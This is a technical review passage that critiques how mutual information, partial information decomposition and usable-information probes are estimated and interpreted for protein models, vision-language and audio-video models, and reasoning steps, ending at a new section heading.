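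Yauw and colleagues then had each model solve the mathematics problems three times with different random seeds. For problems with peaks, they divided the number of peak tokens common to all three runs by the number that appeared in any run. The average was 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. Some of the variation between runs is unavoidable because the models wrote different text each time. The peak that recurred most often in each model was the token that usually opens its responses, such as "Okay" in Qwen-14B. Yauw and colleagues conclude that peaks from a single run can support statements about the overall distribution of peaks, but not about the importance of particular tokens.

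They also report that problems with "Genuine" reasoning have fewer and weaker peaks than those solved by luck. This appears to be backwards. A problem counts as Genuine if the model solved it in all three runs and at least one peak recurred in all three, so it must have peaks. Of Qwen-14B's 120 "Lucky" problems, 99 had none. The comparison is also partly circular because the groups are defined by their peaks. A more independent test, comparing problems that a model always solved with the rest, showed no significant difference in how consistently peaks recurred.

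### The claim about protein interactions

The protein claim concerns epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. If two mutations each reduce a protein's fitness by 0.2 but together reduce it by 0.7, the extra 0.3 is a second-order interaction. A third-order interaction is an effect of three mutations that their separate and pairwise effects can't explain.

*ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) first reported signs that ESM-2 loses more of its information about third- and fourth-order interactions than about first- and second-order ones. Such a loss would matter to anyone using the model to predict how several mutations act together, as in protein engineering or drug resistance research.

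They used measurements of GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies, with mutations at four positions. The method has five steps:

1. Choose one alternative amino acid at each position. Together with the originals, these give 16 variants, which form a "cube". The study used 8,210 cubes.
2. Add and subtract the 16 fitness values to isolate the interaction for each subset of positions. There are 15 subsets: four single positions, six pairs, four triples and one set of all four.
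3. Apply the same calculation to each of the 2,560 coordinates of ESM-2's embeddings of the variants.
4. Train a MINE critic to estimate the MI between the results of steps 2 and 3, separately for each subset and each of 31 stages of the network.
5. Divide the estimate at the last stage by the highest estimate at any stage. This ratio is the retention.

The researchers trained a separate critic for each subset because a single critic for several subsets could score well just by recognizing the subset. They then averaged the retention within each order, and subtracted the mean of the first two orders from the mean of the last two:

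| Order | First run | Replication, cyclic pairing | Replication, reordered pairing | Replication, random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| Contrast | −0.107 | −0.017 | −0.011 | +0.015 |

In a robustness check, the researchers removed every cube with the amino acid leucine at position 41, and the contrast grew to −0.184. This had seemed to strengthen the original result, but they ran the check only once, so it gives little information about variation between runs.

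The replication repeated all 1,395 critic fits, and the estimates differed from the originals by an average of 0.081 nats. The contrast changed by 0.090, of which 0.074 came from the one subset that contains all four positions. That subset makes up half of the higher-order mean, and its retention rose from 0.808 to 0.955.

The last three columns come from the same trained critics and differ only in how the researchers re-paired the held-out examples. Cyclic pairing shifts the list of fitness interactions by a fixed number of places, while the other methods first reorder the examples or shuffle the fitness interactions at random. For MINE, estimates from cyclic pairing averaged about 70% of those from the other pairings, possibly because neighbouring cubes in the list share amino acids. The shifted pairs would then resemble true pairs, which lowers the estimate.

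Rahimimovassagh and colleagues conclude that they have no robust evidence that ESM-2 selectively loses higher-order information, and none that it retains all orders equally.

### Why choosing the peak exaggerates the loss

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then audited the measurement and traced much of the instability to the retention ratio. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to have a large positive error, so the estimated peak is too high and the retention is too low.

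Suppose the true MI is 1 nat at all 31 stages, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The largest of 31 such errors averages about 2.06 standard deviations, so the estimated peak averages 1.21 nats. The estimate at the last stage still averages 1 nat, so the retention is about 0.83 even though no information has been lost.

| Standard deviation of each estimate (nats) | Average estimated peak (nats) | Average retention when nothing is lost |
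|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

This bias creates a contrast between orders when the ratio of noise to signal differs between them. In the first run, the variance between critic seeds rose from 0.006 for first-order interactions to 0.024 for fourth-order ones, while the average MINE estimate at the last stage fell from about 1.00 to 0.66 nats. With averages over three seeds, the same calculation gives retentions of about 0.92, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.78 for the four orders even if no information is lost. The contrast would be about −0.07, more than half the reported −0.107. This estimate is rough because the true MI probably changes between stages and the observed lower-order retentions were higher than the calculated ones.

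To avoid the bias, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues subtracted the average higher-order estimate from the average lower-order estimate at the last stage. Across critic seeds, the standard deviation of this difference was 6% to 34% of its mean. The standard deviation of the ratio-based contrast was 54% of its mean with cyclic pairing and 1,416% with reordered pairing.

The second of those figures exaggerates the improvement because the mean was very close to zero. The standard deviation was about the same for every pairing. With cyclic pairing, where the mean was further from zero, the relative spread fell only by a factor of two to three. The new statistic also measures something different. It shows whether the last stage has lower estimates for higher-order interactions, but not whether the network lost that information on the way. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that retention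 has become stable.

### Changing the estimator and the computer

The researchers repeated the ESM-2 analysis with three other critic-based estimators. One was SMILE, which clips the scores of re-paired examples, and another clipped the scores of true pairs as well. The differences at the last stage, in nats, were:

| Estimator | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.284 |
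| MINE with all scores clipped | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| SMILE | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| InfoNCE | −0.116 | 0.041 | 0.091 |

Positive values mean that the lower-order estimates were higher. Two of the three alternatives gave consistent signs, but MINE did too, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues don't claim that the alternatives fixed the problem. With the original retention ratio, SMILE gave contrasts of −0.043, −0.032 and +0.010, so changing the estimator alone didn't make the sign stable.

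InfoNCE recovered a strong planted signal with little variation between seeds, but the sign of its estimate changed on the real data. Its success with a strong signal therefore didn't guarantee stable estimates of a weaker one.

The computer also affected the estimates. For one pair of positions at the network's ninth layer, a critic estimated −0.064 nats in the original run and +0.623 in the replication. When the researchers reran the same code, inputs and seed on two machines, the one with an Nvidia V100 processor reproduced the first value to every recorded digit, and the one with an H100 reproduced the second. Small rounding differences can grow over hundreds of training steps, which may explain the discrepancy. But the machines also differed in other hardware, and nobody had recorded which processors the original runs used, so the researchers don't attribute the discrepancy to the processor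 alone.

They present this as a caution from a single case. The gap of 0.687 nats almost exactly matches the largest in the whole comparison, so this was probably the most extreme case. Across all fits, the replication's estimates were on average only 0.003 to 0.013 nats lower, depending on the order. Individual measurements therefore differed between the two runs, but neither run was consistently higher.

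### A planted signal in 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions

The planted-signal tests used the widths of two larger protein models, ProtT5 and ESM-1v, and the same numbers of examples as the GB1 study, but no embeddings from the models. The artificial embedding was

R = gEu + η

where E is a Gaussian number with unit variance, u is a fixed direction of length 1, and η is independent Gaussian noise with unit variance in every coordinate. The gain g sets the strength of the signal. All the information about E lies along u, so the true MI is ½ ln(1 + g²), and every direction at right angles to u is a nuisance dimension. The average estimates over three replicates, in nats, were:

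| Width | Gain | True MI | MINE | MINE with all scores clipped | SMILE | Critic given the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.327 |
| 4,096 | 1.5 | 0.589 | 0.140 | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.582 |
| 5,120 | 1.0 | 0.347 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.375 |
| 5,120 | 1.5 | 0.589 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.550 |

The three ordinary critics recovered 10–14% of the weaker signal and 20–29% of the stronger one. An estimator passed if its estimate with a signal exceeded its estimate without one by at least 0.05 nats in all six comparisons at each width. No estimator passed, although every individual comparison at the higher gain met the threshold. The threshold was lenient, since 0.05 nats is 14% of the weaker signal's true MI.

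The last column comes from a control critic that received only the embedding's projection onto u, a single number. Its estimates were 93–108% of the true MI. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that this control both gives the critic the direction and reduces its input to one dimension. They didn't test intermediate widths, so they can't tell which change mattered.

A direct calculation suggests that the direction could have been found from the data. Multiply each of the 7,352 training embeddings by its value of E, and average the results. The noise mostly cancels, so the average points roughly along u. For an embedding of width d and N training examples, projecting new embeddings onto this average preserves an MI of

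½ ln[1 + g⁴/(g² + d/N)]

This is about 0.25 nats for the weaker signal at width 4,096 and 0.23 at width 5,120, or roughly 70% of the true value. For the stronger signal, it is about 0.5 nats at both widths. The sample therefore contained enough information to find most of the signal, but the critics did not use it. However, the averaging method has an advantage because it assumes a linear signal with equal noise in every direction, while a critic has to search among many possible relationships. Real embeddings may not fit that assumption.

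### The ridge regression results

Ridge regression avoids the randomness of training a critic. It predicts each fitness interaction as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, and a formula gives the best weights directly. On held-out cubes, the average share of variance it explained (R²) was:

| Order | ESM-2 | ESM-1v | ProtT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
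| 2 | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.846 |

These averages exclude the initial embedding layer, where R² was 0.48 for first-order interactions and almost zero for the rest. That layer represents each amino acid separately, so the calculation that isolates interactions between positions cancels everything out.

The results were numerically stable. In a sample of 45 fits per model, recalculating with higher precision changed R² by at most 0.0038, and breaking the pairing between embeddings and fitness reduced R² to below 0.01.

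Ridge regression also gives a rough check on the critics. If the first-order fitness interactions were Gaussian, an R² of 0.983 would require at least 2.0 nats of MI, about twice MINE's average estimate at the last stage. For fourth-order interactions, an R² of 0.824 would require at least 0.87 nats, compared with an estimate of 0.66. The critics may therefore have underestimated the dependence too, and by more for the lower orders. But the interactions may be far from Gaussian, in which case these minimums don't apply.

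R² declines with interaction order in all three models, but this doesn't confirm the original claim, which was about a loss between the peak and the last layer. In ESM-2, R² changed little with depth after the embedding layer, with a standard deviation between layers of 0.003 for first-order interactions and 0.018 for fourth-order ones.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues add that higher-order interactions may be noisier targets. Each combines 16 measured fitness values, so if the true interaction is smaller, measurement errors make up a larger share of the regression target. Part of the decline could then come from the laboratory data rather than the models. The training and test cubes also share amino acids and some variants, so the high R² values may not extend to unfamiliar mutations. Because ridge regression finds only linear relationships, a low R² wouldn't show that the information is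 missing.

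## Attributing a model's answer to image, text or reasoning steps

Researchers use PID for attribution by choosing two parts of a model's input as the sources and the model's own answer as the target. They interpret each component of the decomposition as a contribution to the answer. For a question about a photograph, a large unique component for the text suggests that the model relied on the wording and on what it learned in training, while a large synergistic component suggests that it combined the question with the photograph.

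Four studies from 2026 take this approach. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* compares 26 models that accept images and text, and *How Vision Becomes Language* follows two such models layer by layer. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues) separates the contributions of video and audio. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta) applies PID to written reasoning steps.

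| Study | Sources | Target | How it isolates one source | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis* | Image and text embeddings, averaged over tokens | Probabilities of the answer options | Replaces the other source with noise | BATCH |
| Fang and colleagues | Video and audio embeddings, averaged over tokens | Probabilities of the answer options | Replaces the other stream with noise but keeps the question | BATCH |
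| *How Vision Becomes Language* | Image-token and question-token embeddings, averaged and then compressed | Answer label, or the score of the correct answer | Uses that source's embeddings from the full run | Normalizing flows and Gaussian formulas |
| Halder and colleagues | Current step and all earlier steps, each sorted into 10 clusters | Final answer, sorted into 10 clusters | Counts clusters across variants of a problem | CVX |

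### Answer probabilities over a few options

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* uses only multiple-choice questions because BATCH needs a finite set of possible answers. The paper argues that sorting open-ended answers into categories would make the results depend on how the answers were sorted.

This choice also avoids part of the dimensionality problem. With four options, the sources can carry at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats, about the answer. The model gives a probability for every option, so researchers can calculate the joint MI without estimating any density in thousands of dimensions:

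I(Y;X₁,X₂) = H(average answer) − average H(answer)

Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, and each option is the top choice equally often. The average answer distribution has an entropy of 1.386 nats and each individual distribution has 0.168, so the mutual information is 1.219 nats. With 500 examples, the first-order bias is at most 0.003 nats.

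The same formula gives the MI of a single source if the researcher knows how the model would answer from that source alone. Only the union information, which BATCH estimates, depends on the embeddings.

### How BATCH works

Paul Pu Liang and colleagues introduced BATCH in 2023 to calculate BROJA for continuous embeddings. It searches for BROJA's least informative joint distribution as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples, such as 256. Each has an embedding for both sources and a probability for every answer option.
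2. For each option y, use two small neural networks to turn the embeddings into vectors f₁(x₁,y) and f₂(x₂,y).
3. Pair every first-source embedding i with every second-source embedding j in the batch, and give each pair the weight exp(f₁(x₁ᵢ,y) · f₂(x₂ⱼ,y)).
4. For each option, rescale the rows and columns of this table repeatedly until each source has its original relationship with the answer. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm. The result is an artificial joint distribution Q.
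5. Calculate the information that the two sources carry about the answer under Q, and train the networks to reduce it.
6. On held-out examples, use the final value, I_Q, as the union information.

The four parts then follow from I_Q and the three MI values, as in any BROJA calculation. If the networks miss the true minimum by 0.1 nats, I_Q is too high by that amount, so synergy and redundancy are both 0.1 nats too low and each unique part is 0.1 nats too high. Incomplete rescaling can cause errors in either direction. An example's result also depends on the other examples in its batch, so Fang and colleagues averaged their example-level scores over 50 random batches.

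The embeddings seem to have had little influence in the 26-model study. The study summarized each source's tokens by their mean, their maximum and the last token's state. On one dataset, synergy was the same with all three summaries for two Qwen models (1.112 and 1.088) and changed by at most 0.007 for the other two models. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but the three summaries are quite different vectors, so the answer probabilities probably determined the synergy values almost entirely.

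### Replacing a source with noise

How the study simulates a missing source may explain why. To find out what a model would answer from the image alone, the study replaces every text embedding with random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate as real text. This also removes the question and the list of options, so the model can't tell from the image whether the answer is A or C because it doesn't know what the letters stand for.

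The image alone should therefore carry almost no information about the answer. Since R + U₁ = I(Y;image), redundancy and unique visual information must then be close to zero. The study finds that both are generally small, but this follows from the design and shows little about how the models use vision.

If the image alone carries no information about the answer, every definition of PID gives the same result, provided that no part is negative: all of the text's MI is unique, and the rest of the joint MI is synergy. Suppose that without the image, the model in the example gives 40% to one option and 20% to each of the others. If the favored letter again varies evenly, the text's MI is 0.054 nats and the synergy is 1.165 nats. "Synergy" means only that the image added information once the model had the question, so even a simple question about the color of a car would count as synergistic.

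The exception was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Some models had substantial redundancy on it, and the study suggests that the image and the object's name can each confirm that the object is present. But when noise replaces the question, nothing in the input indicates which object the question was about.

Masking has a second problem. For true MI, the text-only answer must equal the average of the model's answers over all the images that could accompany the text, but the model's answer when noise replaces the image may differ from that average. The text alone can then appear to carry more information than the text and image together, which is impossible for true MI.

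The equations that Fang and colleagues give for their image-and-text analysis show how this could change an attribution. They compare each masked answer with the average answer from *complete* inputs. If a masked model always gives 97% to option A, its answer never varies with the question and carries no information about it. But if the average answer from complete inputs is 25% for each letter, the formula returns 1.219 nats. In this table, the complete input also carries 1.219 nats and the image alone carries none:

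| Model's answer without the image | True MI of the text (nats) | MI by the formula (nats) | Synergy by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for every option | 0 | 0 | 1.219 |
| Always 97% for option A | 0 | 1.219 | 0 |

The image determines the answer in both models, but the second appears to rely entirely on language because it has a fixed preference when the image is missing.

An example in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* points to the same problem. Gemma3, a model from Google, had to identify Massachusetts on a map. It strongly favoured Vermont without the image but answered correctly with it. The decomposition assigned this example high unique language information and no synergy, which the paper interprets as vision correcting a language bias without fusion. But the model abandoned Vermont when given the image, so its earlier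 preference is poor evidence of what determined the final answer. The high value probably measures the model's confidence without the image.

### Synergy and accuracy across 26 models

The 26 models had between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters. The study tested them on MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE, Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images). It used 1,500 to 3,246 examples per dataset to train BATCH and 500 to 1,083 to calculate the parts. It also compared synergy with accuracy, and with the accuracy each model lost when the researchers removed the image:

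| Dataset | Rank correlation of synergy with accuracy | Rank correlation of synergy with accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.400 |

These results depend only on how the models rank, so an error shared by all of them does not affect the results. The image-removal test is useful because it measures accuracy instead of information and deletes the image instead of adding noise. In this test, models with higher estimated synergy depended more on the image on MMBench and POPE.

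But the two measures overlap by design, since both compare a model's answers with and without the image. More accurate models also have more accuracy to lose. The correlation doesn't show that PID adds anything to the simpler measurement of accuracy lost without the image.

The study classifies MMBench and POPE as driven by synergy and the other two datasets as driven by language knowledge. It calls Qwen and InternVL models "fusion-centric" and Gemma and Cambrian models "language-centric". A model's fixed preferences among answers when an input is masked could distort both comparisons, because these preferences may differ between model families and datasets. Comparing each masked answer with the average masked answer would remove the effect of a constant preference.

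During LLaVA-1.5's training, synergy stayed low while the model learned to connect image embeddings with its language model, then rose when it learned to follow instructions about images. The study concludes that fusion develops in this second stage. However, its method assigns equal probabilities to the answer options whenever their combined score is below 0.3. A model that hasn't learned to reply with a letter would therefore have no measurable information, so some of the rise could come from learning the answer format.

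Changing that threshold to 0.2 or 0.4 had almost no effect in the four fully trained models tested. The study does not report a shuffled baseline, results from a second estimator, or how much the results vary between random seeds.

### Video and audio with the question kept

Fang and colleagues avoided the missing-question problem by keeping the question in every condition, so a model could at least try to answer from either video or audio. They decomposed I(Y; video, audio | question) for VITA-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, using questions about music videos.

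| Model | Questions about | Unique video | Unique audio | Synergy | Accuracy lost without audio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | Audio | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 26.2 |
| VITA-1.5 7B | Both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Audio | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Both | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 13.1 |
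| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 4.0 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on video. They also conclude that the models have a "sensory synergy bottleneck", because synergy was low even on questions designed to require both audio and video. Two results that don't depend on PID support the first conclusion. Removing the audio reduced accuracy on those questions by at most 4 points, and giving the model the wrong video reduced accuracy much more than giving it the wrong audio.

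The bottleneck claim compares synergy with the unique parts, so it depends on accurate estimates of their relative sizes. Synergy was 10–13% of the total on questions about both streams, lower than the 12–16% on questions about audio alone. This could mean that the models combine the streams poorly, or that many of the supposedly joint questions can be answered from the video alone.

Unique audio information is also a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy depends on audio. For VITA-1.5 it was almost the same for both kinds of question, but removing the audio lowered accuracy by 26.2 points for one and 1.6 for the other. The two measures can legitimately differ, since audio can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. The value of 0.60 therefore doesn't measure how important audio is for answering correctly.

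In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues used PID-based scores to weight image questions during further training. They gave more weight to questions where combining image and text seemed to offer an unused benefit, and less to those where the text dominated. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored 64.3% on MMStar, a visual reasoning test, compared with 62.0% after unweighted training and 63.0% when examples were chosen by how much the image mattered.

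The gain shows that the scores can rank training examples usefully, which doesn't require accurate absolute values. But the ranking multiplies two PID ratios by a separate measure of how much more certain the model becomes with both inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate PID's contribution. The same method reduced Gemma3-12B's score from 56.2% to 54.3%.

### Hidden states instead of missing sources

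*How Vision Becomes Language* uses embeddings from a normal run, with neither source removed. At each of 32 layers, it averages the embeddings of the image tokens and, separately, those of the question tokens. It compresses the averages with principal component analysis, keeping 95% of the variance, then uses normalizing flows to make the data approximately Gaussian and applies the minimum-MI rule. The data come from at least 900 correctly answered questions for each of six tasks.

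In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, the study attributes about 82% of the information to language alone and about 6% to vision alone. It concludes that the model translates visual evidence into language representations early instead of combining the two at the end.

"Language" here means the positions of the question tokens, and the embeddings at those positions can include information from the image. So the 82% doesn't show that the answer came from the wording of the question, and the paper doesn't claim that it did. This figure also measures a different quantity from the language-unique information in the 26-model study, where the image was absent.

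The absolute values are too large to be credible. The total ranges from 13.6 to 32.0 bits across tasks, but the measured entropy of a label in a sample of 900 can be at most 9.8 bits. Even 13.6 bits would require more than 12,000 equally common answers.

An appendix instead defines the target as the model's score for the correct answer, which is continuous and so has no such limit. The decomposition then describes how strongly the model favoured the right answer, not which answer it chose. For a single Gaussian target, 32.0 bits would exceed the 26-bit ceiling of double precision and mean that the embeddings left only 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of the target's variance unexplained. Ordinary Gaussian bias can't account for such totals, since it would add only about 0.1 bits with 128 compressed dimensions and 900 examples.

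Two other details are inconsistent:

- The minimum-MI rule always sets one unique part to zero, but in most tasks both are positive. Averaging several decompositions could produce this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.
- The abstract puts final synergy below 2%, while the paper's own table of results for LLaVA-1.5 implies 2.5% to 11%, depending on the task.

The paper advises caution about absolute values and relies on the shape of the curves, which had an average correlation of 0.96 between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. But the two models share a vision encoder design and the study used the same estimator on both, so a common bias could produce similar curves.

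To test the explanation causally, the researchers stopped question tokens from receiving information from image tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that unique visual information, synergy and total information would all increase. All three increased in two of the six tasks, but total information fell slightly in three others.

The language result is harder to reconcile with the theory. If visual evidence reaches the question tokens by this route, blocking the route should reduce the information those tokens carry about the answer. Instead, unique language information rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits in the spatial relations task. The paper interprets this as compensation by later layers, but the question tokens no longer had direct access to the image.

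The intervention is sound, but the paper measures its effect with the same estimator and doesn't report how accuracy changed, so the experiment can't independently confirm the estimates. The paper also reports no shuffled baseline or second estimator. It mentions repeated training with different seeds, but its tables don't show the spread between runs.

### Repetition in reasoning steps

Halder and colleagues used PID to find reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones. A single solution provides only one example, so they asked another language model to rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They embedded the text with a separate small encoder and sorted the embeddings into 10 clusters. They then applied CVX, the version of Liang and colleagues' method for discrete variables. A step counts as repetitive if

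R − η × max(U, S) > 0

where U is the current step's unique information and η is a constant of at least 1.

The method analyses the written text, not the internal state of the model that produced it. It can therefore show that a step is predictable from earlier text, but not whether the model needed that step to reach the answer.

Fifty examples are too few for three variables with 10 clusters each, which have 1,000 possible combinations. If the clusters were equally common and all three variables were independent, the average mutual information estimate would be 0.81 nats for each source and 1.93 nats for both together, although the true values are zero. Estimated synergy would exceed estimated redundancy by 0.31 nats under any definition that satisfies the three basic equations. This bias would make the method miss repetition. Each rewritten problem is also based on the previous one, so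 the examples are not independent.

The researchers also varied the number of clusters, using 1,000 variants of one problem instead of 50. They report that the overall pattern was stable, but the classification of step 5 changed. The step's score is its redundant information minus η times its unique information, with η = 1.25. With 10 clusters, the redundant information was 0.628 and the unique information 0.382, so the step scored +0.15 and counted as repetitive. With 20 clusters, the values were 0.699 and 0.565, so it scored −0.01 and no longer counted as repetitive.

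This problem also shows that clustering can create unique information. The task is to find how many hours someone runs per week if they run x miles a day, 5 days a week, at 10 miles an hour. Only x varies, and it appears at the start of the solution. The earlier steps therefore determine the answer, and no later step can have unique information about it. Yet with 10 clusters, step 4 had 0.710 unique information and only 0.362 redundant information, because the encoder and the clustering had discarded much of what the earlier text contained.

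On a dataset in which annotators had marked redundant steps, the method was 61.9% accurate, compared with 51.6% for a text similarity measure and 48.4% for an information gain measure. Because the researchers set the score's threshold on labelled data, this is evidence that the score detects some repetition even if its parts are inaccurate.

Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each solution and found that the average count rose with the solution's length, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.95. Some correlation is likely whatever the score measures, because longer solutions usually have more steps that could be counted. A model they trained on solutions with fewer repetitive steps produced shorter solutions with similar accuracy. That result holds whether or not the PID values are right, but solutions with fewer repetitive steps also tend to be shorter, so it doesn't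 separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

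## Information that is present and information that is used

An attribution claim can fail even if the MI is finite and the researcher knows it exactly. Suppose we knew the true MI between each layer of a language model and some property of the input text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. We would then know how well an ideal observer could predict the property from each layer, but not whether the model's later layers could extract it, or whether they do.

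### The data processing objection

Researchers often look for a property in a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the embeddings while the network itself stays fixed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing amounts to estimating MI, and that this makes it a poor way to study a network. If S is a sentence, R its embeddings and T a property of the sentence, the argument is:

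1. The network computes R from S alone, so by the data processing inequality I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
2. Different sentences almost certainly have different embeddings, so an ideal observer could recover S from R. Therefore I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R).
3. The two quantities are equal.

BERT, a language model from 2018, gives every sentence a different embedding, so its embeddings hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. The same is true of any network with random weights that gives every sentence a different embedding. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore measure only how predictable grammar is from text. True MI doesn't show whether a layer makes information easier to extract, because it doesn't depend on how much computation the extraction takes.

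Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Since an ideal observer could recover the word from its BERT embedding, that embedding can't contain less information about the word's part of speech than the fastText vector does. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. They attributed this to limited training data and called for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

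*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the mathematics but rejects the premise that probing should estimate MI. It points out that if every sentence had its own whole number, those numbers would have the same MI with any property as BERT's embeddings, although the embeddings are far more useful.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) give a different reply in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, attributing the problem to the assumption of unlimited data. They measure how much information a learner with given prior beliefs can extract after seeing N examples. Processing can increase this quantity, and it can be negative when the learner overfits. With very little data, predictions made from BERT's embeddings were worse than predictions that ignored them.

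The original objection therefore rules out one interpretation of probes but not their use. A probe's result depends on what the probe can compute and how much data it has, and these limits make the result informative about the network.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the first of these limits part of the definition. Let V be a class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor's loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

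I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary MI. V must include predictors that ignore X, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V also includes a predictor that matches a label's overall frequencies, usable information about that label can't exceed the MI.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same MI with its topic as the decrypted text, but ordinary language software can extract almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message.

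The same thing can happen between two layers of a network. Suppose one layer has two activations, a and b, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. They match for questions and differ for statements. The next layer keeps a and replaces b with c = |a + b| − 1, which it can compute with two ReLU units. c is +1 for questions and −1 for statements. Since b = ac, the map between the layers is one-to-one and the MI with the sentence type can't change.

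| Class of predictors | Usable information in (a, b), nats | Usable information in (a, c), nats |
|---|---|---|
| All predictors (ordinary MI) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Networks with two hidden ReLU units | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Linear classifiers | 0 | 0.693 |
| Linear classifiers with no weight above 1 | 0 | 0.380 |

A linear classifier learns nothing from a and b because each is equally likely to be +1 for questions and for statements. Only the measurements restricted to linear classifiers detect the useful computation done by the next layer.

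Language models show changes of this kind. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to identify each input token from its hidden state. The probes' accuracy fell in the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. If different inputs always have different hidden states, the true MI between the hidden state and the token's identity was the same in every layer.

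### What becomes easier, and what now depends on the class

Usable information is easier to estimate than MI because the researcher no longer has to consider every possible relationship. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples differs from the true value by at most

4 × complexity + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The complexity term measures how easily the class fits random data, and it typically shrinks as one over the square root of N. B limits how extreme the logarithms of the predicted probabilities can be. If no predictor gives any label a probability below 1%, B is 4.6. With 10,000 examples and 98% confidence, the second term is then 0.28 nats. This guarantee is loose for a label with 0.693 nats of entropy, but it improves with more data, and the number of examples needed doesn't grow exponentially with the information.

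The drawback is that every result now depends on V. The tiny coordinate from earlier is +0.000001 for questions and −0.000001 for statements. A linear classifier with unlimited weights extracts all 0.693 nats from it, so the jump at zero remains. If no weight can exceed 1, the classifier extracts about 0.0000005 nats and the jump disappears, but the result then depends on the units again. Multiplying the second layer in the table by 10 would raise the last entry from 0.380 to 0.693 nats. A penalty on large weights, which many probes use, has a similar effect.

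Hewitt and colleagues treat the class as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. A probe can instead copy the part of the network that would have to read that property. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with exactly the structure of an attention head, the component that lets one token's embedding draw on others. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits (21.6 nats) of information about its grammatical structure. The probe extracted 28.0 bits (19.4 nats) from BERT, while a more restricted version extracted only 23 bits (16 nats).

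This comes closer to measuring what the model can use, but it still gives only an upper limit on what the component does use. None of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure, although several heads together might represent it.

A comparison between layers also depends on what the researcher treats as already known. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much two layers of ELMo, an older language model, add to the word's own vector when predicting parts of speech. When they subtracted the word vector's score from each layer's, usable information fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. When they instead gave the probe both the word vector and the layer, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so half the apparent loss was information that the word vector already supplied.

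### Control tasks

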